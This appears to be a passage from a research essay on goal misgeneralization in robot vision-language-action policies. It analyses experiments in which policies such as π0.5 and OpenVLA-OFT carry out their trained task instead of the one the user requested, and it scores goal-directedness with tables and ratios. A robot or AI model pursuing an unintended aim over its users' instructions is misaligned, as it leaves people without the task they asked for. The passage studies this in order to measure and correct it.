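The robot policies do worse on persistence and obstacles. A scene shortcut is tied to its scene by definition. π0.5 followed a wrong object that had moved 10 cm, but this kind of correction seems to work only near the end of a familiar movement. A better obstacle test would put a box between the arm and the bowl and see whether the arm goes around it.

The robots look most goal-directed when they resist instructions. In the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT nearly always carried out the usual task when Xie and Alanwar asked for something else. But resistance is little evidence of a goal if the words could not have affected the robot's movement. Rajcic and Søgaard make a related point with a stone placed in the mouse's maze. Since the stone can't move, its behavior couldn't show whether it craves cheese.

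*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) deals with this by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve if it made full use of its capabilities. The score is 1 for full use and 0 for random performance, as in the ratio

(actual − random) / (achievable − random)

An agent with poor skills can therefore be fully goal-directed at a task it often fails. We can apply this idea roughly to the experiment in which Fang and colleagues removed the trained object from one suite's scenes. The success rate after removal estimates what is achievable, and random success is close to zero.

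| Policy | Requested task, trained object present | Requested task, trained object removed | Ratio | Original task, trained object present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.1% | 14.4% | 0.08 | 80.7% |
| π0 | 34.4% | 51.1% | 0.67 | 19.1% |
| π0.5 | 24.4% | 54.4% | 0.45 | 56.9% |

By this estimate, π0.5 used less than half of its ability on the task the user requested, and OpenVLA-OFT used almost none. The ratios are rough, because a scene with one fewer object is also easier. But unlike a success rate alone, they separate what the policy could do from what it did.

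Even a consistent tendency needs the right description, because any policy maximises some measure, if only "make exactly the movements this policy makes". *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) avoids this trivial result by scoring a system on variables that exclude its own actions. For a robot, those variables would be the final positions of the objects. An arm that closes on the empty spot where the milk used to be would get no credit for pursuing a goal.

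Choice tests can narrow the description further. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did. When Chen and colleagues swapped a robot's target with another object, the policy π0.5 usually went for whatever was now in the target's place. "Move the thing at this spot to the basket" therefore describes that policy's behaviour more accurately than "Get the soup into the basket".

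### What easy removal shows

A tendency that disappears after a little retraining may not seem to deserve the name of a goal. Fang and colleagues tested this on a real arm with four alternative tasks, after training π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of the main task in each scene. The table adds up the successes over all four tasks, with and without Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG):

| Demonstrations of each alternative | Successes without CAG (of 40) | Successes with CAG (of 40) |
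|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 30 |

Without demonstrations of the alternatives, guidance helped with only one of the four tasks. Two demonstrations of each alternative helped more than guidance alone, and combining demonstrations with guidance worked best.

The old habit gave way quite easily, but this doesn't show that it was never a goal, since people also give up goals, sometimes after a single conversation. The number of demonstrations needed to remove a tendency measures how entrenched it is. Shah and colleagues suggest fine-tuning as a test for capability. By that test, quick retraining is evidence that π0.5 was able to do what the user asked and did something else, which strengthens the case for goal misgeneralization.

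The removal may also be shallower than it appears. The policies that Jang and colleagues trained to hold still stopped completing tasks when given meaningless text, but carried on as before when the instruction named an absent object.

### Two readings of the same policy

On the deflationary reading, the policy that places the bowl maps images and words to movements, its training explains the mapping, and there is no further fact about whether it has a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard support this reading with the example of a maze without cheese, where random wandering is indistinguishable from looking for cheese.

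On the dispositional reading, we don't need to settle what the policy is "really" after, and Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't require that either. A stable tendency to put the bowl on the cabinet when someone has clearly asked for the plate is already something to predict, measure and correct.

The dispositional reading seems more useful for the policies in these experiments, although "goal" is probably too strong a word for most of what they do. Their habits are narrow and often depend on a particular spot on a table, which may partly reflect how they were trained. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent can only misgeneralize a goal if its training was diverse enough to give it robust abilities, because otherwise it tends to memorize sequences of actions. Fine-tuning on a few dozen LIBERO tasks provides little such diversity. A policy with much broader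 training would have fewer accidental regularities to rely on, but if it picked up an unintended aim, it would be better at pursuing it.

Diagnosing misalignment does not reduce to finding failures to follow the instruction, on either reading. Even a robot with no goals can follow "pick up the crisps" exactly and still crush them into crumbs.
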